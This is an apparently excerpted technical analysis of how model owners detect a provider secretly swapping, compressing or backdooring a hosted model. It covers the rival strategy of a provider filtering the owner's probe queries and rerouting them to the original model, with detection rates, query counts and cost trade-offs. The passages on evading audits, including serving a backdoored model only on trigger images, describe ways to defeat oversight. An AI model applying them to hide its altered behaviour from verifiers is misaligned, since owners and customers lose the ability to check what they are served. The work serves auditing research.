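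The PublicCheck result contradicts the earlier trials. With an autoencoder, Wang and colleagues would have had to accept an FPR of about 50% to catch 90% of these images, while the random forest caught 98.1% at an FPR of 1.0%. The datasets differ, but weak earlier detectors are the likelier explanation. The autoencoder test reduced each image to a single number, while the forest combined dozens of measurements, most of them from inside the model.

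### A host that doesn't know the method

A provider that doesn't know which method the owner uses can run the combined detector described earlier, which has one forest for each of the five methods. It caught every image from IBSF, SDBF and SSF, 98.7% of PublicCheck's and 90.8% of MiSentry's, at a false positive rate of 3.3%.

When Hoque and colleagues left the owner's method out of the training data, recall fell to 54.4% for PublicCheck and 65.7% for MiSentry. It stayed at 98% or above for IBSF, SDBF and SSF, which all adjust pixels in similar ways and seem to leave similar traces.

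Those two averages combine very different results. For PublicCheck, recall was between 84% and 94% on traffic signs and between 2% and 16% on ImageNet. Traffic signs resemble each other, so an unusual image may stand out more among them than among ImageNet's thousand kinds of object. For MiSentry, recall ranged from under 2% to 100%.

An owner shouldn't rely much on the provider's ignorance of the tests, because all five methods are public and a provider can train on all of them. PublicCheck makes this even easier for the provider, because a trusted server supplies test images to any paying customer, and the provider can pose as one.

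In these trials, Hoque and colleagues also set thresholds to aim for an FPR of 5%, but a provider that can reroute flagged queries may accept a far higher rate. In one pairing, the detector that was not trained on PublicCheck's images flagged 65.6% of them at an FPR of 3.0%, with an AUC of 0.960. If the scores for PublicCheck's images and genuine images were normally distributed with equal spread, the provider could raise recall to 95% by flagging about 20% of genuine images.

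### How many queries the owner then needs

Hoque and colleagues used the measured share of queries that escape the detector and change label to calculate how many queries the owner needs for a 95% chance of seeing ten label changes.

| Queries | Share that escape the filter and change label | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | at most 0.002% | at least 708,000 |
| SSF | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| IBSF | 0.016% | 96,400 |
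| PublicCheck | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| Genuine images | 7.0% | 221 |
| PublicCheck, filtered by a detector trained on MiSentry | 22.8% | 66 |

The owner would need only about 30 IBSF images or 70 MiSentry images if the provider didn't filter queries. When the provider does filter, even MiSentry takes more than ten times as many queries as genuine images do. If the provider knows the method, the owner would therefore do better to send genuine images.

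The exception is a provider whose detector was trained on a different method's images. A forest trained on MiSentry's images caught only 25% of PublicCheck's, the worst transfer between any two methods in the study. As a result, 66 PublicCheck images were enough for the tampering test, less than a third of the number of genuine images needed.

The largest figures in the table are rough. The trials used 4,500 images per method. The detector missed five of the IBSF images (99.89% recall), and the estimate of 96,400 queries is based on those five. It missed none of the SDBF images. The SDBF figure of 708,000 treats 135,000 combinations of image and altered model as separate trials, but whether the detector catches an image doesn't depend on which altered model the provider is running. With only 4,500 independent images, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.07%, which reduces the lower bound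 on the number of queries to about 48,000, still more than 200 times the number of genuine images.

The tests in the IBSF and PublicCheck papers count a single changed label as proof of tampering. Under that rule, the owner needs about 42 genuine images or 490 filtered MiSentry images, so genuine images still require fewer queries. Requiring several changed labels makes sense if an honest provider might change one by accident, for example by running the model at lower numerical precision. *API-TAIL* (2026), which audits language-model services, warns that comparing a service with a single reference copy confuses legitimate deployment choices with model substitution.

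The figure of 221 is also an average over mild and severe alterations. Quantizing the model changes the label of about one genuine image in five, and the owner would need only about 70 images to detect it. The provider can't filter out genuine images, but the owner needs roughly 6,500 of them to detect a change as subtle as a retrained last layer.

### Attempts to hide the queries

One MiSentry setting controls how well its images blend in by keeping the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how unsure the model is, within a band taken from genuine images. Hoque and colleagues narrowed this band for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last column of the table multiplies the share of images that escape detection by the share that change label, assuming the two are independent.

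| Entropy band (percentiles of genuine images) | Recall | Labels changed | Images that escape and change label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 95.0% | 26.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 to 90 (default) | 91.0% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| 40 to 60 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 4.9% |

Hoque and colleagues stress that the narrower band makes the images less sensitive. On these figures, though, the owner still gains overall, because the share of useful queries more than triples. That share remains below the 7% average for genuine images. Even in the narrowest band, the provider could detect 46.7% of the images from their internal representations alone, which the entropy limit doesn't control.

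Their own method, MAZE, starts from genuine images and, like MiSentry, looks for changes that make altered models' outputs differ from the original's. But it accepts a changed image only if its representation stays close to those of genuine images and the model's prediction isn't unusually uncertain.

A detector trained on MAZE caught 60.5% of MAZE's images at a false positive rate of 5.2%. That figure overstates how well MAZE hides its images, because in 26.2% of cases MAZE found no acceptable change and sent the genuine image unchanged. The detector caught 76.4% of the images that MAZE did change.

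These images changed label 7.19% of the time, hardly more often than genuine images. Hoque and colleagues calculate that the owner would need 216 of them, slightly fewer than the 221 genuine images needed, but their calculation leaves out the filter. If the detector catches 76.4% of these images and its misses are independent of label changes, the owner needs about 900 and would be better off without MAZE.

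Another option is to send carefully chosen real photographs, as *FBI* (2022) does. It needed at most two queries to tell a model from its variants, except for variants made by pruning the last layer of five of the 35 models. Twenty crafted sensitive images failed to distinguish some of the mildest variants.

The theorem applies to choosing images as well as to altering them. Suppose 10% of customers' photos are borderline and change label half the time under tampering, while the rest change 2% of the time. An owner who sends only borderline photos raises the chance of a label change from 6.8% to 50%. But a provider can flag every borderline photo, which catches all of the owner's queries at an FPR of 10%. The provider can't catch them all at a lower rate, because real photos contain no artefacts that would distinguish the owner's from the customers'. Whether a 10% FPR is acceptable depends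 on how much harm a false positive does.

### What the detectors pick up

SSF has the smallest sensitivity gap of the five methods. The theorem guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 52.9% against it, but the detector reached 99.8%. Under four of the six kinds of alteration, SSF's images changed label slightly less often than genuine ones, so a provider looking for sensitive labels would hardly notice them.

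Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of what their detectors recognise comes from the way each method makes its images. The MAZE results support this, since the detector caught three-quarters of the altered images even though they were no more sensitive than genuine ones. The false positives also support it. Filtering at an FPR of 1.20% lowered the share of genuine images that changed label from 7.095% to 7.011%, so about 7% of the wrongly flagged images had changed label, roughly the same rate as for genuine images overall. A detector that responded mainly to sensitivity would have flagged the sensitive images more often.

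SSF is a less clear case. It makes the model's output probabilities react to small changes in the weights, but those probabilities can shift a good deal without changing the label. This is of little benefit to an owner who sees only labels, but the provider sees everything inside the model. SSF may therefore be detectable partly because of sensitivity that the label-based gap doesn't measure.

A new method could in principle avoid the artefacts, but not the gap. If IBSF's images differed from genuine ones only as much as their gap requires, TV would be 0.387, and a provider that accepted a 5% FPR could catch at most 43.7% of them, though these would probably be the most sensitive ones. Nobody has yet made such images.

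All of these trials used image classifiers. For language models, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, search for prompts that maximise

sensitivity − λ × entropy,

where sensitivity is how steeply the entropy of the reply's first word changes as the weights change. The second term favours prompts with a nearly certain reply, so that ordinary randomness doesn't look like tampering. Five such prompts detected light retraining with an accuracy of up to 98.80%. But the search finishes with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which tends to produce gibberish, and the owner has to send each prompt repeatedly to see how the replies are distributed. A provider could probably catch these prompts with a perplexity filter or by counting repeats.

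### What a false positive costs a host that reroutes

Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can't treat every query as a test, because its service would lose quality. This is true if the provider refuses flagged queries or answers them at random, but a provider that reroutes them to the original model gives up only part of its gain from cheating.

Suppose a provider secretly replaces a model with a compressed version that costs 30% as much to run. If it does this for every query, it saves 70% of its running costs. With a filter, it runs the original on the share of traffic it flags, so it saves

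70% × (1 − FPR),

less the cost of the detector. Fingerprint queries are too rare to matter here.

| FPR | Running costs saved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 3.3% (the combined detector) | 68% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 56% | 31% |

If the host in the earlier ownership example refused flagged queries at an FPR of 56%, it would have been better off without the stolen model. At the same rate, this provider still saves nearly a third of its costs, and none of its customers gets a worse answer because of the filter.

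In practice, the computing bill doesn't shrink so smoothly, because the original model has to stay loaded in memory to answer flagged queries promptly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists GPU memory as well as computation among the costs that tempt providers to substitute models. A large provider that would need 20 servers to run the original for all its traffic could flag 5% of queries, keep one server for the original, and handle the rest with six servers running the compressed model. A small provider whose traffic fits on one server would still need that server for the original, so it would save nothing.

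Running the detector could also use up what the provider saves by serving a compressed model. Hoque and colleagues define their detectors on the original model's outputs. Running the original on every query to find the sensitive ones would cost more than serving it honestly. To keep the saving, the provider would have to use the compressed model's outputs instead, and their trials don't show how well that works. Recall might be lower, because quantization and pruning move the boundaries the detector relies on.

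### When keeping the original defeats the purpose

A provider that compresses a model to save storage saves nothing if it also keeps the original. If it compresses VGG-16 to a forty-ninth of its size, storing both models takes 2% more space than storing the original alone. A provider that doesn't keep the original can't reroute flagged queries to it, so the false-positive rate is irrelevant.

Backdoors are the opposite case, because a provider that plants one doesn't need to save computation and so has little reason not to keep the original model. It may not even need a fingerprint detector, because it knows the trigger. It can use the altered model only for images that contain the special pair of glasses and answer everything else with the original. The owner's test images will then get the original labels, however sensitive they are, except for any that happen to contain the trigger.

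Filtering is less likely if an outsider, rather than the provider, tampers with the model. *VerIDeep* considers attackers who alter the model while the owner is uploading it, or who break into the provider's storage. These attackers can't necessarily control how the service handles queries, and an honest provider has no reason to filter queries, so a handful of sensitive images will usually reveal the change.

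A provider might also want to make the model worse, and the IBSF paper mentions providers who damage a competitor's model to gain an advantage. For these providers, a false positive undoes some of the sabotage. In the example with borderline photos, tampering changes 6.8 of every hundred labels, and 5 of those are for the borderline photos, which make up 10% of the traffic. A provider that wants to save money loses a tenth of its savings by rerouting these photos, while a saboteur who reroutes them undoes about three-quarters of the damage.

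### Genuine queries and partial cheating

If the owner tests with genuine images chosen at random, the provider can't tell the test queries from ordinary traffic, and its false positives become expensive again. Suppose the owner sends 221 such images and counts one changed label as proof of tampering. A provider that reroutes at random then has to send 99.7% of all its traffic to the original model to have a 95% chance of passing, so cheating saves it almost nothing. If the owner requires ten changed labels, the provider has to reroute only about 65%, and with the compressed model from the earlier example it would still save about a quarter of its running costs.

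Serving the compressed model on only some requests is therefore a serious option. *API-TAIL* calls substitution on a small share of requests the "hard and economically relevant regime", since it saves money and leaves most responses unchanged. A provider that substituted the compressed model on 20% of requests would save 14% of its costs, and the owner would need about 1,100 genuine images to see ten changes. A good detector would save the provider far more, because it would allow substitution on nearly all requests.

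The provider can improve on random rerouting by choosing the images on which the two models are likely to disagree and sending those to the original model. In the borderline example, rerouting a tenth of the traffic this way cuts the rate of changed labels from 6.8% to 1.8%, and the owner would need nearly 900 genuine images instead of about 230. But customers would have noticed the cheaper model on those same images, so the more thoroughly a provider hides from this kind of test, the closer its service comes to the one its customers are paying for.
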